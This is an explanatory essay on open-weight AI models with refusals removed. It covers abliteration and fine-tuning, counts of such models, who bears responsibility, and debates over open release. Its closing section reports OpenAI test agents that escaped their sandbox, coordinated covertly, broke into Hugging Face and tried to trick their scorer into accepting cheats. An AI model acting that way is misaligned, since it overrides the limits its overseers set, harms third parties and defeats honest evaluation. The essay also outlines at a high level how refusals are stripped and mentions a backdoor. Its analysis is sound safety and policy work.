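# Open-weight AI models without guardrails: marginal risk and who is responsible

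## What an open-weight model without guardrails is

Model weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how an AI model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral AI have released open-weight models, and OpenAI has released some alongside its closed ones.

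Before release, developers usually train a model to decline requests that they consider harmful. Once the weights are public, other people can remove that behaviour and share the altered copy. The result is an unguarded model, which its makers often call "uncensored". Thousands of unguarded models are free to download, and they raise two linked disputes. The first is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, such as what a person could already do with a search engine. The second is about who is responsible for harm among the four parties involved: the original developer that trained the model, the modifier that changed it, the host that stored or ran it, and the user who typed the request. Some writers hold the user alone responsible, some argue that open release makes AI safer overall, and others want developers to be responsible for what they release.

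An open-weight model has to meet fewer conditions than an open-source one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the code and training data and the licence forbids certain uses. Few developers of open models also publish the training data. Someone who downloads one therefore gets a finished model that they can alter at will, with little record of how the developer made it.

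### Two layers of guardrails

Guardrails are the safety behaviour trained into a model and the filters and monitoring placed around it. The trained behaviour consists of refusals. Workers show the model which requests to decline and how, and further training stores that pattern in the same weights as the model's other abilities. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the refusals too, and they last until someone changes the weights.

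The other layer lies outside the model and includes filters on what users type and what the model writes back, staff and software that watch accounts for misuse, and checks on who the customers are. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the leading closed developers often rely on a combination of training, filters and enforced usage policies. They add that none of these methods gives reliable assurance for an open-weight model.

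All of this outer layer runs on the developer's servers. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer bypasses those servers, so the developer cannot filter or log the requests. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but the user decides whether to switch it on. In a joint paper, Microsoft and Nvidia likewise warned corporate customers in October 2026 that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). Both companies are interested parties. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and is the buyer of Hugging Face, the largest public site for downloading them, and the paper's advice leaves the work of adding safeguards to the customer.

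Users can also get past a closed model's refusals with carefully worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and news reports have linked chatbots with guardrails to real violence. But a jailbreak works on one conversation at a time, and the developer can fix the weakness or close the account. A change to downloaded weights is permanent, and the developer cannot patch it.

### Taking the refusals out

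People remove a model's refusals in two general ways. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case ones that show it complying. Abliteration edits the weights directly so that the model stops refusing. It grew out of a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

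Removing a model's guardrails costs very little compared with training the model. Until late 2025 this required some understanding of the model's internals, but automated tools now do most of the work. Financial Times journalists removed the guardrails from a Meta model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Developers have looked for ways to make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues expect such methods to make tampering more costly at best, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

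Abliteration removes nearly all of a model's refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores how consistently models decline requests that a terrorist might make. One small Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after abliteration, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The score measures whether a model provides what the tester asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer.

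Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge. A model acquires most of its abilities in the first and largest stage of training, before developers train it to refuse requests. An unguarded copy has the same knowledge as the original, with the same gaps and errors, so the original's capabilities limit how much the copy can help someone do harm. Some developers have tried to reduce those capabilities by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological hazards, but that one test on gpt-oss found it ineffective.

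Fine-tuning can teach a model new material as well as change how it behaves. Someone who trains a model on a large body of hacking data may add skill while removing refusals. Download sites give such models the same labels as models that have only lost their refusals, so the word "uncensored" in a file's name doesn't show whether the model has also gained skill.

### What open release changes

In a February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues identified five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Some of its many co-authors worked at Hugging Face and Meta, which both have an interest in open release, but the list is descriptive, and people on opposite sides of the dispute can accept it.

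The first property is broader access. Developers can limit downloads by age or licence, but these limits are hard to enforce. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers it had approved. Lack of expertise and the price of computing still hold people back, though these barriers have fallen unevenly. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, 41% of the entries were models with three to eight billion weights, which run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The strongest open-weight models are far larger and need server hardware that few individuals own.

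Anyone who holds the weights can customise the model by compressing it, adapting it to a neglected language or training it on their own records. They can also train away its refusals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers who sell fine-tuning as a service face a similar problem, although they still control the process and can withdraw the service.

Open models can also run on a user's own machines without an internet connection. This lets a hospital or a bank use one without passing confidential data to a third party, but it gives the same privacy to users with bad intentions.

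Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If OpenAI stopped distributing the file, every existing copy would still work.

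The last property is weak monitoring. By default, the original developer does not see how people use an open model, whether they run it at home, on rented cloud machines or through a company that specialises in running models. Some monitoring is possible in the third case, because the company knows which models it is running and the developer could make arrangements with it.

Developers of open-weight models cannot recall them and can do little to monitor their use, and these two limits bear most directly on responsibility. The developer of a closed model can limit harm after release by noticing misuse and stopping it, but the developer of an open model gives up both abilities on publication. Defenders of open release reply that the developer does so knowingly, in exchange for benefits that depend on the same loss of control.

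### From developer to user

Casper and colleagues add that open models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. Each party controls and sees different things. Hosts have two rows in the table because storing a file and running a model are separate businesses.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
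| Original developer | Training data, refusals, licence, the decision to publish | Downloads from its own page |
| Modifier | Which behaviour to remove or add, and how to describe the result | Its own tests, and downloads from its own page |
| Host that stores models | Which files stay up, and on what conditions | Descriptions, uploading accounts, download counts |
| Host that runs models | Filters, logs and customer checks | Requests and answers, if it keeps them |
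| User | The request, and what happens to the answer | The whole exchange, but little of the file's history |

10a Labs traced one model through most of this chain. Mistral AI, a French company, published a mid-sized model with 24 billion weights. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, then commissioned an unguarded version from Eric Hartford, the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of such models. Hartford argues publicly that people should be able to have models without built-in refusals. His version combined fine-tuning with edits to the weights, and Venice.ai reported a refusal rate of 2.2%.

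Volunteers, whom the usual account of developers, modifiers and users leaves out, then compress unguarded models into formats that suit home computers and publish the copies under their own accounts. They made 73 such copies of the Venice model on Hugging Face. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that remove refusals and at least 1,011 that repackage models, and only 24% of the first group also belonged to the second. Repackaging is also much more concentrated than refusal removal, with three accounts producing 52% of all the compressed copies.

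If Hugging Face removes a modifier's original, the repackaged copies therefore remain in other accounts and on other sites. One of the three large repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and the firm says copies deriving from that account's 936 files are still in circulation. 10a Labs concludes that acting against the few large repackagers would affect supply more than acting against the many modifiers. The firm did not test this, and others might replace those repackagers because repackaging takes little skill.

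Venice.ai, which ordered the modification, also hosts the model on its own machines and charges customers by volume of text. Like a closed developer, such a host processes every request on its own hardware, so it could rebuild the outer layer of guardrails. Hosts vary in the safeguards they provide. A service that launched in September 2026 sells access to an unguarded version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It offers a moderation layer that customers configure themselves, and it had no robust identity checks at launch, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

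10a Labs found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used either Venice.ai's service or its Dolphin model. They included chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. The people who run such projects choose the requests and decide what to do with the answers, but they know much less about what they have downloaded. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba open-weight model that, when triggered, made it hand over the credentials of the project it was working on. An unguarded model that has passed through several anonymous accounts can expose its user to the same attack.

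### How many there are

Counts of unguarded models vary severalfold, mostly because they use different definitions. NPR counted only abliterated models on Hugging Face and found about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, in a story carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. 10a Labs included every method of removing guardrails and every copy, and found 12,360 repositories (a repository is one page of files on the site) from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original unguarded models and 8,164 held compressed copies. These totals are approximate because a language model sorted the entries in a single pass with no human check. Lin, Li and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found more than 11,000 by tracing how models on such sites derive from one another, which can identify unguarded models even when their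 names don't indicate it.

In the latest and largest count, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories in late September 2026 that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards, CBS News reports. The count includes copies and relies on uploaders' claims, so it does not show that the total has grown fivefold since NPR's count in May.

Figures on how much these models are used are even weaker. The maker of one tool for removing guardrails told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The maker has an interest in the tool's success, and one person or automated system can account for many downloads. 10a Labs instead counted projects built on unguarded models and found 1,643 on GitHub. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious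 and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

The growth in supply is fairly clearly due to an automated tool for removing guardrails that appeared in November 2025. By 10a Labs' count, modifiers published about 89 original unguarded models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. The average time between the release of an open-weight model and the appearance of an abliterated version has also fallen, from more than 24 days in 2024 to under three days now, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of the Tech Against Terrorism findings.

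### How far open models trail closed ones

An unguarded copy of a model can do roughly what the original can, so the argument about risk depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This gap is usually expressed as a delay. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a broad index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time since.

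The gap is wider on hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar gap on its overall measure, with DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, though it ran those tests in April 2026.

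Whether the gap is closing is less certain. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A more recent article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, could fall to nine months behind. The reasons given are tighter American controls on chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

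A capability that first appears in a public closed model reaches an open-weight one about three months later on general tests and six or seven months later in hacking. A version without refusals follows within days, so these delays are roughly how long the capability stays behind guardrails. The wait can be longer because, as Raschka notes, closed developers may reach a given level privately before they release anything. The delay behind their internal models would then be longer than the gap in public scores. The leading open-weight models are also too big for a home computer, so anyone who wants one without refusals has to rent hardware or use a host that runs it. The unguarded models that people run on their own laptops are smaller and further behind.

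## The view that the user alone is responsible

Some people who remove refusals from open-weight models argue that whoever uses the altered model bears all the responsibility for it. Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, gave an early and full statement of this view in his essay *Uncensored Models* (2023). Readers had been asking him how he altered several earlier models, and before explaining, he gave four reasons why such models should exist.

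### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford's first argument is about culture. Many open models of the time had learned to refuse from training examples that ChatGPT generated, so they inherited OpenAI's choices. He thought those choices reflected American popular culture, American law and a "liberal and progressive political bias". He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own, and that even if one correct set of values existed, it need not be OpenAI's.

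Later research partly supports him, though it found a different slant from the one he described. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked commercial models for material criticising governments around the world. According to its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of requests about permissive ones. The testers sent the requests from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States, and criticising a foreign government is lawful in both countries. In LMU Munich's *The other side of AI safety*, Ball and Hackemann add that the methods that block dangerous content can also block legitimate information, though this concerns what the methods make possible, not what models have been measured doing.

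The second argument is that refusals get in the way of lawful work. Hartford's main example is that many models won't help a novelist write scenes of rape, torture and murder like those in *Game of Thrones*. He also mentions erotic role-play, and he defends plain curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how someone builds a bomb is completely different from building one.

Hartford also argues from ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he writes, comparing the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. He believes a program that runs on his machine should answer his questions and not argue with him.

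The last argument is a technical one, that an organisation that wants to set its own rules needs a model that doesn't already contain someone else's, so somebody has to publish one without any. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, Hartford said that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI. One reader asked beneath the essay how neutral such a base could be. Hartford had set out to remove "biased" answers as well as refusals, and the reader suspected he would only add a bias of his own.

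The essay ends with the claim that readers are responsible for what they do with the models' output, just as they are for "whatever you do with a knife, a car, or a lighter". Of the four arguments, only the one about ownership gives some support to this claim. The other three are reasons why unguarded models should exist, and a person could accept them all and still hold the modifier partly responsible for any resulting harm.

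Hartford also has interests of his own. Venice.ai commissioned a model from him, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind Dolphin. He told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project and could only decide whether he thanked it by name.

### Weidmann on tools and power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann made a similar case in 2026. He wrote the automated tool whose usage figures the Financial Times reported in May. He told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times.

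In an NPR interview, Weidmann compared an AI model to a search engine because both process and retrieve information and have many uses. He said criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools", WXXI News reports. But the company that runs a search engine can log searches, remove results and respond to a court order, and nobody can do this for a model on a private computer. The comparison works better as a claim about information. If an ordinary search already turns up what the model provides, the person who removed its refusals has added little risk. This marginal risk may differ from one subject to another.

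Weidmann also objected to big AI companies setting the limits. "There's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable," he said, and he called the resulting climate stifling. He feared that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". He was working to keep his tool available in case hosts took abliterated models down.

A company can quickly give way when a politician objects to its model. At a Senate hearing, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist, and told the company to shut it down. Google disabled consumer access the next day, according to *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* by Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Copies that people had already downloaded would have kept working,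 which is the kind of independence Weidmann wanted.

Weidmann's argument about power has a gap, though. Governments and large companies will have stronger models than the public whether or not people can freely download unguarded copies of weaker ones. Publishing those copies removes one advantage of the powerful, access to models that don't refuse requests, but not their lead in capability. The argument also bears on responsibility only indirectly. If modifiers were held responsible for crimes that strangers commit, many would probably stop publishing, and ordinary people would lose the access he was defending.

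Shortly before his death on November 29, 2026, Weidmann published a last post on GitHub. Newsit's *Γερμανός ερευνητής AI βρέθηκε νεκρός* (2026) gives its text in Greek. He wrote that control over models would become a matter of freedom of thought rather than free speech, because AI would become the lens through which people see the world, not just a tool for tasks. That prediction strengthens the case for letting people choose their own model. But it is hard to reconcile with his comparison to a search engine and with the idea that the user alone is responsible. If a model shapes how people see the world, it also shapes some of the choices for which the argument holds them solely to blame.

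### Lawful uses

Some people who warn about unguarded models also describe good uses for them. Noam Schwartz runs Alice, an AI security company that tested altered models with the Financial Times and found that they answered questions about biological weapons and malware. He told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. A security tester often has to ask a model for the same things as an attacker, so a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the other. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

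GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts Weidmann's tool, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, on the related grounds that such code has "educational value" and helps the security community.

Private users have more mixed reasons. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to generate pornography. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie announced Ajax, an altered Alibaba model for home computers, and promised a "freer, less restricted AI experience", according to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. Ajax searches the web and handles email and calendars. An open-weight model with its refusals intact would refuse few of those tasks and would be just as private.

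The lawful share of total use is unknown because 10a Labs could classify most of the GitHub projects it found only as ambiguous.

Some of these uses support open publication more than others. A police force or security firm could get an unguarded model under an agreement with a supplier that checks its customers. Their needs justify making such models but don't require posting them for anonymous download. Novelists and hobbyists are too many and too scattered for such checks, so their case for open publication is stronger. But they usually lose less when a model refuses, and they can sometimes jailbreak a guarded model or use a less cautious one instead.

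### The argument from free choice

Neither Hartford nor Weidmann sets out the reasoning in steps, but their comparisons with tools suggest an argument of this form:

1. A model on a person's own computer produces an answer only when that person asks for one.
2. The answer harms nobody until someone decides to act on it.
3. A person who freely and knowingly decides to do harm is responsible for that harm.
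4. The people who supplied the model did not make that decision, so they are not to blame.

Most people would accept the third step, but the fourth doesn't follow from it, because one person's blame for a harm doesn't rule out another's. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend shares the blame for the crash, even though the friend chose to drive. A defender of the view can reply that the lender knew this particular friend was dangerous, whereas a modifier knows nothing about any particular downloader. That difference is real, but a modifier whose files reach a large public can be nearly certain that some people will misuse them. Makers of cars and knives can be equally certain that some buyers will misuse their products, and few people blame them for it, so the view depends heavily on whether a model resembles those goods.

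The first two steps also have exceptions. Some outputs, such as sexual images of real people, can do harm just by being made or shared. The first step fits Hartford's 2023 models, which answered questions, better than it fits an agent. PewDiePie built Ajax for an always-on assistant that can browse and handle email. If such an assistant causes harm its owner didn't foresee, the owner freely chose only to switch it on, and that choice is less closely linked to the harm.

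Even where all four steps hold, blaming the user alone will prevent or repair harm only if the user understands the tool and the authorities can find and punish them.

Automated tools have removed most of the need for expertise, so fewer users can now be assumed to understand what they are running. Schwartz says a laptop that costs about $400 is enough. Some users are themselves at risk. When a 404 Media reporter asked a Dolphin model about suicide, it first gave a warning and a helpline number, but it answered when the reporter insisted. A person in a crisis is not the free and informed adult the argument assumes, and holding users responsible does not protect them when they are the victims.

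Hunter worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement. He has seen some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful approval, which ordinary search results don't offer, and he fears the effect on someone who has no other social contact.

Finding the user is harder with an open-weight model because nobody else sees the requests. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The claim came to light because the person posted it where others were watching. But investigators rarely depend on a record of what a suspect asked a chatbot. A bombing leaves evidence whether or not the bomber used AI, and police have long caught people who learned their methods from books and websites. The loss of records matters more for remote, anonymous crimes,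 such as phone scams, and for plots that police hope to stop in advance.

Defenders of this view would punish misuse rather than limit the technology. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published an attack on his essay and a defence of it, both written by OpenAI's model at his request. The defence proposes educating users, enforcing laws against misuse and leaving extremist groups to the police. Hartford saw some validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

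Punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or a fraudster in a country that won't extradite, and a culprit with no money can't compensate victims. Societies accept these limits for ordinary crimes, but the limits become harder to accept as the damage one person can do grows. The case for holding only the user responsible therefore depends partly on uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it.

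### Hartford's disclaimer and his exception for public services

Hartford's closing line addresses the people who download his models, so whatever its legal force, it can only settle matters between him and them. Someone who loses money to a scam written with the model never read or agreed to the disclaimer. Blackburn likewise objected to Gemma as the subject of its invented stories, not as a customer. Modifiers also can't use their own disclaimers to decide what victims may fairly expect of them.

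Hartford himself accepts refusals in some settings. He writes in his essay that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing AI services to resist answering dangerous questions, and that refusals also protect the company legally and politically. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. He wants it "in the hands of the service providers", each of which would choose its own rules.

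This division of labour is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the user is responsible. If a host can prevent harm by refusing, its decision not to refuse contributes to the harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to a modifier who offers a file to anyone. Hartford could answer that a public service reaches everybody, while running a model at home takes some effort and intent. That answer is weaker than it was in 2023, now that volunteers compress unguarded models to run on home computers.

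PewDiePie asks people to use Ajax responsibly, but he also says that he excluded harm to oneself or others. On his lawyer's advice, he adds that the model is "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware could not tell where the real limits lie. Under Hartford's scheme, whoever runs the service sets the limits and may choose to have almost none, as Venice.ai did. A person who runs the same model at home has no host to set them.

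## The view that open release makes AI safer overall

Many companies and researchers accept that open-weight models carry risks, including the risk that people will strip out their refusals, but argue that restriction would do more damage. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, makes this argument, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. Defenders of open release can hold this view without agreeing with Hartford that the user alone is responsible.

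### What prompted the letter

A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the news rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions the same day.

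Officials had discussed such steps since 2025. They had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Sources said the administration was also weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

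The signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot, but the software developer Simon Willison read their letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limit on open weights. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), he calls that worry reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

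### The case in the letter

The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that developers cannot control a model after releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This description covers unguarded models, though the signatories never mention them explicitly. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

Supporters of open release argue partly that it allows more scrutiny. A closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, while anyone can examine an open one, look for weaknesses and build safeguards. They cite open-source software, which underlies most of the internet, as a precedent, but the comparison fits only partly. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. A flaw in published weights stays in every copy already downloaded, so finding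 it mostly helps developers improve later models. Weights are also much harder to read than code, so a hidden backdoor can sit in a model that anyone is free to inspect. Outside research can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. Abliteration, for example, grew out of published work on how models refuse.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use to detect and simulate attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion earlier that month was the obvious example.

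Another argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's shutdown in June is good evidence, because one government letter cut off every customer at once. A letter could not have cut off customers running open weights on their own machines. Critics of open release worry that a government could not switch off a dangerous open model either.

The letter's case for competition is mostly economic. Open weights let small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and they keep customers from depending on one supplier. This relates to safety because fewer people would then depend on the decisions of a few companies.

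The signatories also ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". They and their critics disagree most sharply on this point. Waiting for evidence makes sense when a government can correct its mistake later, but nobody can recall published weights. The signatories can reply that restrictions also do lasting damage if they drive developers overseas, as the letter predicts. Their rule is easier to accept for limited, repeated harms such as fraud than for a single catastrophe.

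### The signatories' interests

Many of the signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing, and Hugging Face's business is built on open models. Nvidia gains because open models spread demand for its chips beyond a handful of leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

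Some signatories have a stake in unguarded models in particular. They include Venice and Andreessen Horowitz, which have backed Hartford's work on Dolphin, and GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's tool.

The companies on the other side have just as much to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones undercut them. Both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies, which were planning to go public, would use the White House to lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. The camps overlap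 somewhat, since OpenAI signed the letter late. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter appeared.

Both sides have money at stake, so it makes sense to ask which claims are believable without trusting the people who make them. The letter's concession about modified copies is its most credible part because it goes against the signatories' interests. The claim about competition needs the most caution because it comes partly from companies that dominate chips and cloud computing. More competition among models would leave those companies' positions intact or even strengthen them.

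### Benefits to research

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues made a more careful case for open weights, arguing that they speed up science, including safety research, because researchers can study and alter the model itself. Researchers who can only use a closed service see the model's answers and have to trust the company about the rest. The company can also change or withdraw the model in the middle of a study.

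They add that weights are not enough for several kinds of research. To find out whether a model has amplified a bias or merely copied it, a researcher has to compare the model with its training data. That data would also show whether test questions had leaked into training and inflated the model's scores. Few developers of open models publish their data, so outsiders can examine these models less thoroughly than the letter implies.

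Kapoor and colleagues also think open weights can reduce the risk that many products depend on one model and fail in the same way, because developers can adapt an open model in different ways. But they doubt that open models will make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated. That doubt is relevant to a letter whose leading backers include Nvidia.

Most of these benefits come from publishing weights and don't require anyone to remove refusals. Research into refusals is an exception, since scientists often have to disable a behaviour to learn how it works, but they don't have to publish the modified model.

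### Sanfilippo on accidents inside laboratories

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, has argued in reply to Amodei that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's risks. On his blog, antirez, he writes that an event leading to human extinction is possible. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, when staff test a new model or misjudge how powerful it is.

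Sanfilippo thinks the danger is a leak from one of the companies that warn about open release. He reasons that developers release open models after testing them and after similar models have been on sale for a while, so the most capable models at any moment are unreleased ones held by a few companies. Such a model takes up only a few terabytes, and one person with access and bad intentions could leak it.

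The timing argument is right about where new capabilities first appear. It is a weaker defence of unguarded models, because the similar models already on sale have guardrails, and open models soon lose theirs. A leak may also never happen, and companies can work to prevent one, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to everyone.

On biology, Sanfilippo agrees with Amodei that developers could leave dangerous branches of science out of the training data. He thinks a model trained this way would not help much even if a user supplied the missing texts, because it can only process a limited amount of text at once. This matters to his case because one of the two disasters he fears most is a few individuals creating a deadly virus. But filtering is voluntary, and tests so far have given conflicting results on how well it works.

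He also makes the letter's point about defence more concretely. If a closed developer leaves volunteer maintainers of open-source software out of its security programme, they will miss bugs they could have found, while well-connected people get access and others train open models to do the job. He proposes a joint international safety organisation for the laboratories, because he doesn't think a company should be the only judge of its own model's safety.

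### The Hugging Face intrusion

An accident of the kind Sanfilippo describes took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its public products, the company explained on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). The models worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. Another, an internal research model that the company never meant to release, carried out most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

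There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (copies of a model that take actions by themselves) kept working on them long after running out of legitimate ideas. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their environment with programs and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work by leaving messages on an improvised board. Some guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers.

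The attack began on July 9. The agents set up a base in a customer's unsecured application on Modal, a cloud service. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and exploited further unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's servers. Within days they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The activity ended on July 13, after Hugging Face's staff and detection software caught it.

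The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also obtained credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. Such tampering could have reached everyone who downloaded an affected file.

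OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI has since calculated that software it already used elsewhere to monitor its models' reasoning, but had not switched on for these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

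On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and the agents' later moves against OpenAI's own network. Still, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. OpenAI says this did not improve the agents' scores.

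### The investigators' choice of model

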